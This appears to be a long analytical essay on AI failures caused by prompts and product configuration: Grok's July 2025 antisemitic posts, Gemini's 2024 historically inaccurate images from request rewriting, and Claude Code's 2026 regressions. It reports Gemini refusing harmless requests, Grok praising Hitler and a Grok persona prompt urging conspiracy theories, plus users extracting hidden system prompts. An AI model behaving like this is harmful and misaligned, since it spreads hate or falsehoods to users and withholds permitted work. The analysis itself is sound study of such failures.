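The exchange that drew the most attention roughly follows this pattern, with each question prompting a worse answer from Grok. A troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in floods in Texas "future fascists". According to Maginative (2025), a user asked Grok to identify the person in a screenshot, and Grok named Steinberg and added "that surname? Every damn time". Asked what it meant, Grok said it was referring to a meme about Jewish surnames. Asked which historical figure could best deal with "anti-white hate", it named Hitler, then described rounding people up and sending them to camps.

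Mirroring doesn't explain Grok's first antisemitic remark so well. The troll's post was vile, but its target was dead white children, and the remark about a Jewish surname appeared in Grok's own reply. Other posts in the thread may have already contained the meme. In *No, Grok, No*, a commentary from that week, thezvi also warns that a message to Grok could contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot might not show everything the model received. But Engadget reports that in some cases Grok made Nazi references without any prompting. Where nothing in the thread or the search results suggested the antisemitism, it must have come from associations in the model's weights, and mirroring would explain only why Grok agreed and escalated.

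### The "politically incorrect" line

Two similar phrases caused a lot of confusion. xAI blamed a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically *correct*, which came from the deprecated set and which xAI had never published. Most early reports blamed a line in the public prompt about claims that are politically *incorrect*.

On July 10, Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, named the lines on media bias and political incorrectness in Grok's public prompts as the likely root of the problem (*14 posts tagged "grok"*). Two days later, after xAI had published its account, he added that the company blamed a different set of prompts, and that the line about offending people appeared nowhere in the history of the published ones.

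On the evening of Tuesday, July 8, GitHub, where xAI publishes its prompts, showed that the line allowing politically incorrect claims had been removed, according to a Verge report reproduced on the site techyes. xAI released Grok 4 the next day, and The Decoder found a similar permission in the new model's prompt. After xAI apologized, the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims, but under a stricter condition. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes the prompt as requiring "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims".

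These dates allow a rough comparison:

| Period in July 2025 (Pacific time) | "Politically incorrect" line | Deprecated set |
|---|---|---|
| July 6 to 11 PM on July 7 | In the published prompt | Inactive |
| 11 PM on July 7 to 3:13 PM on July 8 | In the published prompt | Active |
| From the evening of July 8 | Absent from the Grok 3 prompt | Inactive |
| Grok 4's launch and the revision after the apology | Present, later with a stricter condition | Inactive |

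The public line was in place for at least a day before the old instructions returned, and Grok did not begin praising Hitler in that time, which fits xAI's account. xAI also restored the line for Grok 4, which it probably would not have done if it believed the line had caused the failure. But Grok 4 has different weights, and the new condition may have made the line safer.

Grok was already behaving badly in the first of these periods. According to thezvi's account of the weekend, it said that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". It also told users that Jewish executives dominated the leadership of major film studios, and that some people thought this explained "subversive" themes in their films. Much worse replies came later, but instructions that returned at 11 PM on July 7 can't explain anything Grok posted on July 6. At best, xAI's account explains the most extreme part of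 a decline that had already begun.

The public line permitting Grok to be politically incorrect was still in the prompt when the old instructions, including the order to match the thread's tone, came back. Together, the two may have had more effect than either would alone. xAI has not said whether its ablations tested that combination. It removed both at about the same time, so the bot's recovery is not evidence of which removal mattered.

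### Prompt or foundation model

xAI's explanation put the fault entirely outside the model. The cause was an update to a code path, and this was "independent of the underlying language model", as The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* quotes the company. In August, Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, told House members the same in more detail. Jewish Insider, which obtained her letter, quotes her as writing that the incident involved no changes to "model parameters, training data, or fine-tuning" and that the fault lay in "the bot's integration layer on X".

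On July 12, the day xAI's apology appeared, Musk gave a different impression, posting that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both a "woke" chatbot and "mechahitler". He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt, "but there is too ...". He said the next foundation model would be much better.

xAI's explanation and Musk's complaint could both be true. xAI claimed that a configuration failure had raised the rate of extremist replies. Musk complained that, with the model's existing weights, he could find no configuration that kept both extremist replies and replies he would call woke at low rates. A model can have that problem for months, and an accidental prompt change can still cause a sudden outbreak of extremist replies one night.

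Some evidence from outside xAI supports the company's account. thezvi wrote at the time that, by all reports, the private Grok behaved normally and only the public one went wrong. If the same weights answered in both places, the difference must have come from the prompt, the threads or other settings. xAI said that no other service was affected, but this claim also comes from the company itself. The two versions were also used differently, since users were not provoking the private one in front of an audience.

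According to Futurism, a person who had worked closely with Grok models told The Information that the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies, but that a new version on X seemed to lack basic controls that companies usually add after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. This fits xAI's account if those controls were filters. If they were fine-tuning, the public bot ran on different weights from other versions of Grok, and the fault was partly in those weights.

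The phrase "independent of the underlying language model" goes too far if it means that the weights contributed nothing. The prompt asked for offensive candour and a matching tone, and the model responded by praising Hitler, where another model might have made rude jokes. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that other companies' models "can't be pushed into racism" by adjusting a system prompt. thezvi was similarly confident that adding the public line to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar. Neither reported a test, and both wrote before xAI published the deprecated lines, so these are informed guesses. They are plausible because other experiments have shown the same prompt edit changing one model's answers but not another's.

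If Grok readily produces Nazi ideology once certain filters are gone, House members asked in their July letter, why shouldn't an observer conclude that the patterns are in its "training data and model weights"? Lim's reply that nobody had altered the weights doesn't answer this objection, because the weights could have contained the tendency all along while the usual prompt kept it rare.

Musk's remark is weaker evidence against the model than it looks. He complained about garbage in June, when he thought Grok sounded too much like the mainstream press. On July 13 he said that the internet contained a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense and a much smaller one of right-wing nonsense. So he was complaining that the model leaned left and that pushing it right through the prompt produced something grotesque, not admitting that xAI had trained a Nazi model.

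Musk's admission is still important because it means he didn't think the prompt gave him fine control over the model's politics. Roon, a commenter whom thezvi quotes, argued that a model prompted into an ideology contradicts itself, and that doing it properly takes thousands of carefully written training examples. The New York Times reran old prompts and found, according to The Decoder, that xAI's edits moved many of Grok's answers to the right, but that it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. Musk's few hours of editing were hardly a systematic experiment, but his conclusion agrees with Roon's argument and the Times's results.

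Most likely, the code update caused the outbreak and the weights determined how offensive Grok's posts became. A model with better safety training might have followed the same instructions without posting anything close to praise of Hitler.

### What rests on xAI's word

xAI investigated its own failure and chose what to publish. Outsiders could confirm the times when the bot started and stopped misbehaving, because the posts were public, but most of the explanation in between has no independent support.

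xAI had promised in May to publish Grok's system prompts, but the eleven deprecated lines it blamed in July were not in the public files. The update had added them to the live bot without changing the published prompt. Willison criticised xAI for updating the public files by hand. Anyone can now test the lines in a prompt on a Grok model, but failing to reproduce the posts would prove little without the rest of the configuration, the threads and the exact model version.

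It would also help to know the history of those instructions, which xAI's statement doesn't include. The word "deprecated" suggests that xAI had once used them and then retired them. If Grok had run on the same lines for weeks without praising Hitler, something else must have changed, perhaps the model or another part of the prompt. If the lines had caused trouble before, xAI knew they were dangerous and left them where an update could restore them.

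The improvement that Musk announced on July 4 is also unexplained. A user quoted by thezvi noticed that a larger edit two days before the outbreak had removed warnings to be cautious about X posts and search results. Without those warnings, the bot would presumably have been easier for an extremist thread to influence. The same user thought Musk's posts also pointed to fine-tuning, and thezvi considered fine-tuning the most likely main cause, though he was writing before xAI gave its explanation. In the letter, Lim denies that any fine-tuning was involved in the incident. Checking this would require records of which weights were running on which day, and xAI has not released them.

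A July 8 post from the Grok account said xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which sounds like a new output filter, and mentioned updating the model "where training could be improved". xAI's later explanation lists neither the filter nor the training among its remedies. However, Grok generates most of the posts on the Grok account, so this one may not have come from anyone at xAI.

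The U.S. Senate letter of July 21 asked xAI what checks it had actually introduced after May, whether it had tested the May and July updates differently, and whether the tests had given any warning signs. xAI answered in general terms that it evaluates each new model, then tests it again inside the bot with the bot's system prompt. If that is right, those tests did not cover the prompt that ran on the night of July 7, unless xAI also tested the code update.

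### Later incidents

The July failure helped cause another within days. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and gave some users that name. By July 15, xAI had identified the cause and edited the prompt. Willison records the new lines, which instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching in such cases. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to that instruction.

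xAI made another prompt change at the same time to stop Grok 4 from looking up Musk's opinions. The surname problem is the more revealing of the two for the question of how easily a company can undo a failure. xAI had deleted the instructions that it blamed for the July 8 posts and had taken down many of the posts themselves. But by then people had copied and discussed them all over the internet, and Grok's search tool brought them back. No rollback of the prompt could have prevented this.

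Grok's website later exposed the prompts for several of its personas. One prompt explicitly told the model to convince users of conspiracy theories, such as that "a secret global cabal" controls the world, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. Only the exposure was accidental. If that persona told a user about the cabal, it was working as intended, so the remedy would be for someone to decide that the product shouldn't do this, rather than to restore an earlier version or retrain the model.

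Grok's largest later scandal came in January 2026, when users and governments criticized X because Grok had generated explicit images of living people, including minors. xAI then stopped Grok from editing photos of real people, Asianet Newsable reported. Like the July repairs, this change restricted the product, but it doesn't show what caused the failure. A company could impose the same ban whether the fault lay in a prompt, a missing filter, the image model's training, or the decision to offer the feature at all, so the ban alone is no reason to count the scandal as another prompt failure.

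## Gemini's 2024 image failure and the rewriting of requests

A request for a picture of a doctor usually doesn't mention the doctor's sex, age or skin colour, but the picture has to show all three. An image model fills such gaps with whatever was common in its training pictures, so the results often overrepresent some groups. Google's attempt to correct this in Gemini led to the historically inaccurate pictures of February 2024.

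### The skew that Google was correcting

Google published some of the clearest measurements of the problem. *Imagen 3* (2024), its technical report on the model of that name, compares the model with its predecessor, Imagen 2, which generated Gemini's pictures at the time of the failure. Google generated 100 pictures for each of 140 professions with each model, then sorted them by the apparent skin tone, sex and age of the people shown.

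With Imagen 2, 71% of the pictures showed people with one of the three lightest skin tones on a ten-point scale, and almost none showed people with one of the two darkest. Only 30% of the people whose sex was clear looked female. Of the women, 94% looked under 35, compared with 64% of the men. In a separate test, half of the general requests for people produced pictures of only one sex.

Imagen 3 was skewed in the same direction, but less so. The share of light-skinned people fell to 59%, the share of women rose to 36%, and only 15% of the general requests produced people of a single sex.

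Other generators had different defaults. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that in an early trial, the image model produced mostly white, young and female people. But when Baum and Villasenor asked the released version for "a successful person" 20 times in *Rendering misrepresentation* (2024), they got 20 young white men. The direction of the skew therefore depends on the request as well as the model.

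These figures don't show what the right mix would be. Pictures of doctors could match the doctors in the user's country, those in the whole world, or neither. Morris (2024) reports in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, said Google designed its image tools to reflect its "global user base". That choice is defensible for a picture of a person walking a dog, but a poor one for a street scene in Reykjavik.

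### From the request to the picture

Gemini's chatbot read the user's request, wrote a prompt based on it, and passed that prompt to Imagen 2, which generated the pictures. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (2024) takes its title from this arrangement.

One reason companies rewrite requests is that short ones leave out too many details. When Baum and Villasenor asked DALL-E 3 for a banana, the rewritten prompt specified a ripe, unpeeled one on a white background. Rewriting can also add details about people.

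In the notation used so far, let x′ be the rewritten prompt and R the probability that the rewriter produces it. The picture y is then a draw from:

p(y | x, c; θ) = Σ_x′ R(x′ | x, c) · p(y | x′; θ)

Here θ is the image model's weights, and c includes the rewriter. If the rewriter adds a false detail to the prompt x′, an image model that follows the prompt perfectly will put that detail in the picture.

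### One rule applied to two requests

Suppose a company adds a rule to its rewriter that picks one of four ethnic descriptions at random, including "white", for each person in a picture and adds it to the prompt. The numbers in this example are invented. Without the rule, 90% of the doctors the image model draws are white, as are 98% of the German soldiers from 1943. With the rule, the model follows the description it receives, so each group appears a quarter of the time. Every request produces four pictures, each showing one person.

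For the doctor request, a failure is a set of four white doctors, because no single picture of a doctor is wrong. For the soldier request, a failure is any set with at least one man who isn't white, a rule that is close enough to the historical facts.

| Request | What counts as a failure | No rule | Rule always applied | Rule applied only when the request leaves ethnicity open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
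| "A doctor" | All four are white | 65.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| "A German soldier in 1943" | At least one is not white | 7.8% | 99.6% | 7.8% |

The rule nearly eliminates one failure but makes the other almost certain, because it applies even when the request already determines the answer. Overcorrection generally happens when a company measures an error on the cases where it occurs, then applies the remedy to every case.

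The average failure rate can hide the harm the rule does to some requests. If 99 of every 100 requests are like the doctor and one is like the soldier, the rule cuts the overall failure rate from 65.0% to 1.4% and appears very successful. If the odd pictures then spread online and half of all users start asking for historical figures, the rate rises to 50%, even though the company has changed nothing.

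The last column assumes a check that never errs, which is optimistic. "A white veterinarian" is easy to check because the request specifies race. A request for "a pope" specifies neither sex nor century, so the check has to take into account that popes have been men.

### Google's explanation

Google launched Gemini's image generation feature at the beginning of February 2024. On February 21, users began sharing pictures it had made of America's Founding Fathers as people of colour. The Verge describes a set of images that Gemini produced for the prompt "a German soldier from 1943", which seemed to show a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. Google stopped Gemini from generating people on February 22.

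In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, published on February 23, 2024, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan blamed two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests that it mistook for sensitive ones.

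Gemini's refusals seem to have been inconsistent. According to *The Gemini Incident Continues* (2024), a commentary, Gemini refused to depict a white drill rapper on the grounds that the music has its roots in particular communities, but readily depicted a female drill rapper holding a gun. Raghavan wrote that Gemini should honour a request for a white person as it would any other request.

Raghavan's account of the first fault matches the invented rule above. The second is harder to interpret, because he says the caution grew "over time". A model's weights don't change by themselves, so Google must have trained the model further or edited a prompt or filter. He doesn't say which, or whether it happened before or after the launch.

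AP's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* called this a "partial explanation", which seems fair. The explanation also doesn't cover why testing missed the problem. In *Google abandoned "don't be evil"*, Silver argued that a company of Google's size should have tested requests for images of Nazis, since internet users were certain to make them.

Gemini still produced some images of white people. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) recounts that before the pause, a reporter asked for a beautiful woman, an engineer, a teacher and three other subjects, and got white people. A rule as blunt as the one in the example would rarely produce that result across six requests. Google's real rule was probably weaker, or only some requests triggered it. Nobody outside Google knows how often Gemini went wrong.

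### Evidence that Gemini rewrote requests

Google used the word "tuning" and never mentioned rewriting requests. "Tuning" could mean a change to the image model's weights, to the chatbot's instructions, or to a separate rewriting model. A company could also get similar results without rewriting, for instance by generating extra pictures and showing the most varied ones. The claim that Gemini rewrote requests therefore rests on other evidence.

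The most useful comparison comes from a Tom's Guide writer who asked for people in medieval England through ImageFX, another Google tool built on Imagen 2, and got historically plausible results. If both tools used the same weights, the difference came from what Gemini did to requests before they reached the model. The article doesn't give the number of attempts, and Google may have run different versions of Imagen 2 in the two products, so the comparison is suggestive but weaker than a proper ablation.

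About two weeks before the pause, Peter Gostev, an AI specialist, published a way to make Gemini reveal its instructions for images. Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* reports that, by his account, the rewritten prompts explicitly mentioned different ethnicities. Gemini may have made the instructions up, as Grok may have done in 2025, but Gostev published before the scandal, so he wasn't trying to explain it. A press report in the AI Incident Database mentions a similar extraction by someone on X.

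A screenshot on Know Your Meme may show the effect of the rewriting. A user asked for a picture of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, and Gemini declined but offered a text description with "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned". The user had not mentioned any. If the screenshot is genuine, the most likely explanation is that the product had added them to the request, though a chatbot can also misstate what a user wrote.

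The most detailed account is the least reliable. *inside the DEI hivemind that led to gemini's disaster* (Solana, 2024) is a hostile report on Google's politics that drew on anonymous employees. *Gemini is a Committee*, Nayna's equally hostile summary, says that Gemini passed image requests to a smaller model trained specifically to rewrite them for diversity, and that another model then checked them for safety. This would at least reconcile the two stories, because Google could have "tuned" the rewriter and left Imagen 2 alone.

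Google rewrites prompts elsewhere. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a language model that expands prompts for Imagen 3 and 4 and is on by default. But the stated purpose is to improve image quality, and both models came after the Gemini failure.

This evidence makes it very likely that Gemini rewrote image requests and added ethnic descriptions to some of them. These additions probably caused the false historical pictures, but only Google could confirm that.

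### The same technique at OpenAI and Meta

In 2022, OpenAI began countering the same skew by adding words such as "African" or "Asian" to users' prompts, according to the Australian Academy of the Humanities. It publicly described its prompt rewriting for DALL-E 3 four months before Gemini's failure.

In ChatGPT, GPT-4 wrote the prompts for DALL-E 3. After the images in the early trial showed mostly young white women, OpenAI changed GPT-4's instructions so that its prompts described a more diverse range of people. The system card says that this rewriting applies only when a request is "ungrounded", meaning that it leaves details about the people open, a check that the invented rule lacked.

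OpenAI still overcorrected. Early versions added people to scenes that had none and gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. The system card warns that rewriting can change what a prompt means.

OpenAI also compared several ways of rewriting, and scored how closely each matched the behaviour it wanted. The scores have meaning only relative to one another:

| Instructions to GPT-4 | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
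|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Revised | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched with the revised instructions and no second rewrite, because another model would have made the product slower and more complex. This configuration scored 64.0. Revising the instructions raised the score by about 3 points, while adding a second model raised it by at least 10.

Users soon extracted what seem to be the instructions. The version in The Decoder's *Nach diesen Regeln generiert OpenAIs DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT eure KI-Bilder* tells the model to state the descent and gender of each person in "ALL images with people", and to adjust only descriptions of humans. The restriction to humans seems meant to fix the non-human cases. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* notes that different accounts got identical text, which makes it unlikely that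 the model invented it.

The word "ALL" is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that the rewriting was conditional. In practice, the rule seems to have depended on small differences in wording, so it could miss the cases it was meant for. Baum and Villasenor found that "a group of rich people" became "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people", and slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed some diversity. When they asked for "rich people", without "a group of", the rewritten prompt didn't mention diversity and the pictures showed little of it.

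Developers who paid for DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's API also complained about the rewriting. In the OpenAI forum thread *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, one developer objected more to having discovered the practice by accident than to the practice itself.

The evidence about Meta is thinner. Baum and Villasenor report that its Imagine tool also drew criticism for racially diverse Founding Fathers. The press report in the AI Incident Database says its journalists noticed a similar insertion in December 2023, though they inferred this from the tool's behaviour. Still, the evidence suggests that the mistake came with the technique and was not peculiar to Google.

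### What the added words cost, and what a check recovers

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this mistake in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They collected 756 groups of people from historical events, such as the Founding Fathers, and recorded which races or sexes each group included. They then prompted DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion, an open image model, to depict each group, with and without a sentence in the prompt asking for diversity, and used a classifier to label the faces.

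One score is the share of seven racial categories that a picture correctly included or left out. For DALL-E 3, it fell from 64.9% to 56.4% when the researchers added a sentence saying that anyone could belong to the group, whatever their race. The average picture had about 1.3 racial groups too many without the sentence and about 2.2 too many with it. Stable Diffusion's score fell less with the same sentence, from 63.7% to 60.8%.

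The researchers also tested a remedy in which a language model looked up the group on Wikipedia and added what it found about the people's race or sex to the prompt before DALL-E 3 received it. With the diversity sentence still in place, this raised the score to 69.5%, higher than with no intervention. Having a language model reason about the request first, without the lookup, still raised the score to 62.9%.

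This is good evidence that the missing check was the problem, and that a rewriter can promote diversity without falsifying history so often. The absolute scores are less reliable, because the classifier makes mistakes on generated faces, and OpenAI's own rewriting may have affected the DALL-E 3 results even without the added sentence. Even at 69.5%, a picture still gets roughly two of the seven categories wrong. The researchers could not test Gemini, because Google had disabled its generation of pictures of people.

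### The return of people in August 2024

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in February that the feature would return within a couple of weeks. *Google still hasn't fixed Gemini's biased image generator* (Creative Collaboration, 2024) reported in mid-May that it was still missing. Google announced the feature's return on August 28 (9to5Google, 2024), just over six months after the pause. xAI removed Grok's old instructions in far less time.

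Google's *New in Gemini* reports that Imagen 3 replaced Imagen 2 and that pictures of people were first available to paying subscribers who wrote in English. Gemini would not produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, depictions of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Google also mentioned "technical improvements to the product", better test sets and more red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail.

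If rewriting caused the failure, Google could have quickly deleted the diversity instruction. But a rollback works best when the earlier version was acceptable, and this one would have brought back Imagen 2's pictures, in which 71% of people in professions were light-skinned. Google had added the instruction to avoid that result.

The repair changed the weights, since Imagen 3 is a new model. It had a smaller skew to correct, and Google's testers looked specifically for historical inaccuracies and for people who didn't match the group a user had asked for. But new weights alone could not have fixed a fault in how requests were rewritten. Google reports that Imagen 3 follows long, detailed prompts better than Imagen 2 did, so if the rewritten prompt had still specified an Asian woman in a 1943 German uniform, the new model would have been more likely to produce that image.

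Google therefore probably changed the product layer as well. The new restrictions on what Gemini would depict are certainly part of that layer. Google has never said whether it kept, changed or removed the rewriting of requests, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new model and how much from better instructions.

Later leaks suggest that Google continued to steer its image models with written instructions. Willison describes a tester who asked Nano Banana, a newer Google model, to show its general principles as fridge magnets and got a picture of what appear to be its guidelines. Mintlify's *Gemini 2.5 Flash* reproduces a supposed prompt for a later Gemini chatbot, which contains instructions to pass image requests to the image model and leave it to judge them. If the prompt is genuine, the image model also has access to the whole conversation, so it now gets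 the user's own words even when the chatbot adds or drops a detail.

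## Default settings, context handling and serving choices

Grok and Gemini went wrong because of words added to the model's input. A product can also get worse without new instructions, when someone lowers a setting, mishandles the conversation history or changes how the servers run the model. Claude Code, which reads and edits a user's files and runs commands, had several such problems in spring 2026. It often takes dozens of steps to handle one request.

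Anthropic traced weeks of complaints to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Undone | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Prompt line limiting the length of messages | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

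These failures made the tool write worse code and repeat itself, but nothing suggests that they made it more willing to do harm. The account comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check most of it.

### A default that most users kept

A model that thinks longer generally does better work, but the user waits longer and uses up more of their usage limit. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default reasoning effort to high, and the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic changed the default to medium and explained why in a message inside the program.

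So Anthropic made the first change deliberately, after tests had shown a small average loss in performance, but it misjudged how much users would mind. The loss may also be larger on the hardest tasks, where people are most likely to notice it.

Any user could restore high effort with one command. Anthropic added a startup notice and a visible effort selector, but most people stayed on medium. The default therefore determined how well the tool worked for most users. Since April 7, the default has been high again, and higher still for Opus 4.7.

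Anthropic says in the same account that it never intentionally degrades its models. That may be true of the weights, but the company knowingly accepted somewhat worse answers from the product, which is all that users see, in exchange for speed.

### The caching bug, turn by turn

Claude Code resends the session with every request, including the user's messages, the model's reasoning, its edits and the results of its commands. Processing all this from scratch each time would be slow and expensive, so Anthropic's servers cache a processed copy and reuse it as long as the next request begins with the same text. They discard the copy after a period of inactivity.

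When someone returns to a long Claude Code session after an hour's break, the whole context counts against their usage allowance again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme case described by Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code. In a session with 900,000 tokens of context, the first message after the break would use up a significant part of the user's allowance.

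Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning at that point, since the cached copy was gone anyway. The program was supposed to do this once, keeping only the latest block of reasoning, and then go back to sending reasoning in full. But it repeated the deletion instruction in every later request in the session.

Suppose that a session contains three blocks of reasoning, R1 to R3, when the user goes to lunch for over an hour. Assuming that Anthropic meant R1 and R2 to stay deleted, the next four requests would contain:

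| Request after the break | Reasoning sent as designed | Reasoning sent with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| First | R3 | R3 |
| Second | R3, R4 | R4 |
| Third | R3, R4, R5 | R5 |
| Fourth | R3, R4, R5, R6 | R6 |

The first request is correct, so a test that covered only that request would pass. From the second request on, the context still includes every edit the model has made, but not its reasons for most of them.

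A message sent mid-task made this worse because it started a new turn, so the program dropped reasoning from the current task too. Suppose Claude finds two functions with the same name and decides to rename one of them in twelve files. After five files, the user adds, "Update the tests as well." The model now has five files with the new name, seven with the old one, and no explanation. It might finish the job, or treat the five as mistakes and change them back. Users did report forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool.

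The bug also increased the processing that the deletions were meant to reduce. Each deletion changed the text partway through the session, so it no longer matched the cached copy and the servers had to reprocess more of the input. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too quickly.

Some users doubted Anthropic's motives. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the company wanted to spend less on idle sessions and that latency was "a convenient excuse". Anthropic mentions both latency and the user's costs in its account, but shorter requests would presumably save the company money too, so the motives are hard to separate.

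This was a configuration failure by the definition used here, even though nobody edited a prompt. The rule for trimming the history is part of c, and the fault was in code that assembles the model's input, as it was when an update restored old instructions to Grok.

### How the bug passed review

The change got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a test that opens a new session and finishes in minutes would never trigger it.

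Stale sessions may be more common among Anthropic's customers than in its tests, although the company calls them a corner case. Willison counted 11 of them open on his own computer, after closing dozens more that week, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in stale sessions than in recently started ones. He is an unusually heavy user, but leaving a programming session open overnight is ordinary behaviour.

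The bug was hard for reviewers to spot because it arose from the interaction between Claude Code's context handling, the API and the model's reasoning feature, and the code for each could look correct on its own. When Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty change along with the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that a better-informed review could have caught it, but a reviewer that flagged every change would also have done so, and Anthropic doesn't say how often Opus 4.7 flags sound code.

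Staff use did not expose the bug, though it should have been the best safeguard because programmers at Anthropic presumably leave sessions open too. Many of them ran a version meant for testing new features rather than the public one. An unrelated internal experiment with message queues also made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

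Anthropic has not said what share of customers' sessions had the bug. If the display change protected most sessions in Anthropic's tests, it may also have protected many customers.

### The length limit and its ablation

The third change was a system prompt instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task required more detail, at most 100 words in the final reply. Anthropic wrote the instruction for Opus 4.7, but two older models also received it.

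Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, which may explain why the strict word limit did harm. For example, if the model writes that the billing code also uses a certain function, that sentence can influence its next edit, and the limit leaves room for fewer such sentences.

Weeks of testing before the release had shown no loss. During its investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations with lines of the prompt removed to measure their effect. In one evaluation, the line lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed it immediately. It has since tightened its rules for prompt changes.

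Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, say whether 3% means percentage points, or report how many other evaluations showed no drop. An effect of this size is easy to miss, and also easy to see where there is none. Suppose that a test has 500 programming tasks and the model solves 70% of them. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is then:

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 2.9 percentage points

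A real drop of 3 points would look like noise. The test would need about 1,900 tasks for the drop to be twice the standard error, although comparing the two prompts task by task could reduce that number. The more lines and evaluations a company tries, the more likely one of them is to show a 3-point drop by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the same drop appeared in two models, and removing the line was an easy precaution either way.

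InfoQ also reports that a Reddit user "independently confirmed" that the verbosity instructions remained after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user quotes phrases such as "short and concise" but neither of the two word limits, so the complaint may be about other lines in the prompt and is weak evidence that the limits remained.

### Why three faults looked like one decline

Only the first two faults overlapped, from March 26 to April 7. The length limit took effect six days after Anthropic fixed the caching bug. People noticed different problems depending on their habits and the date.

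A user who kept the default effort setting and left sessions open overnight might have had a less capable tool from March 4 and a forgetful one as well from March 26. The effort setting improved on April 7 and the forgetfulness ended on April 10, but the length limit made the code worse again on April 16. A user who set effort to high by hand and opened a new session for every task would have noticed nothing until that limit. Both could reasonably have complained that Claude had got worse, but comparing their accounts would have been confusing because their problems began at different times.

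Repairs were hard to judge for the same reason. People with stale sessions would have kept complaining after April 7, so a successful repair could have looked like a failed one. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its own tests also didn't reproduce the problems.

Some evidence of the decline comes from outside the company. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first towards editing it straight away, and that it reasoned less deeply. Her findings support the users who thought the decline was real, but they don't show how much each fault contributed, since lower effort and missing reasoning could both produce hasty edits.

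### Routing and token selection

Anthropic had already gone through a similar episode in 2025, caused by faults in its servers. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change on August 29 to how the company spread requests across servers, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users could get repeated poor answers while others saw nothing wrong. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The company's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

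The third fault returned because Anthropic removed a patch. In December 2024, the company found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and added a workaround. In August 2025, it fixed what it thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a different bug in the compiler that prepares the model's code for Google's chips. The software then began dropping the most probable token again. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's status log for the incident, did not list Claude Opus 3 among the affected models until September 12, over two weeks after the fault returned. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, but its tests still missed the faults of spring 2026, perhaps because those were in Claude Code and not in the servers.

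According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*, GPT-5 launched in August 2025 with a router that assigned each prompt to one of four variants, with an optional thinking mode. In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the router had been down for "a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He didn't give a cause or say how many users were affected. He also said that OpenAI was adjusting how the router chose between models, so any later improvement could have come from the repair or the adjustment. Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering. In 2026, according to InfoQ, some Claude Code users made a similar complaint on Reddit. They said that the tool passed work to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in detailed logs.

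### When a faster model refuses less

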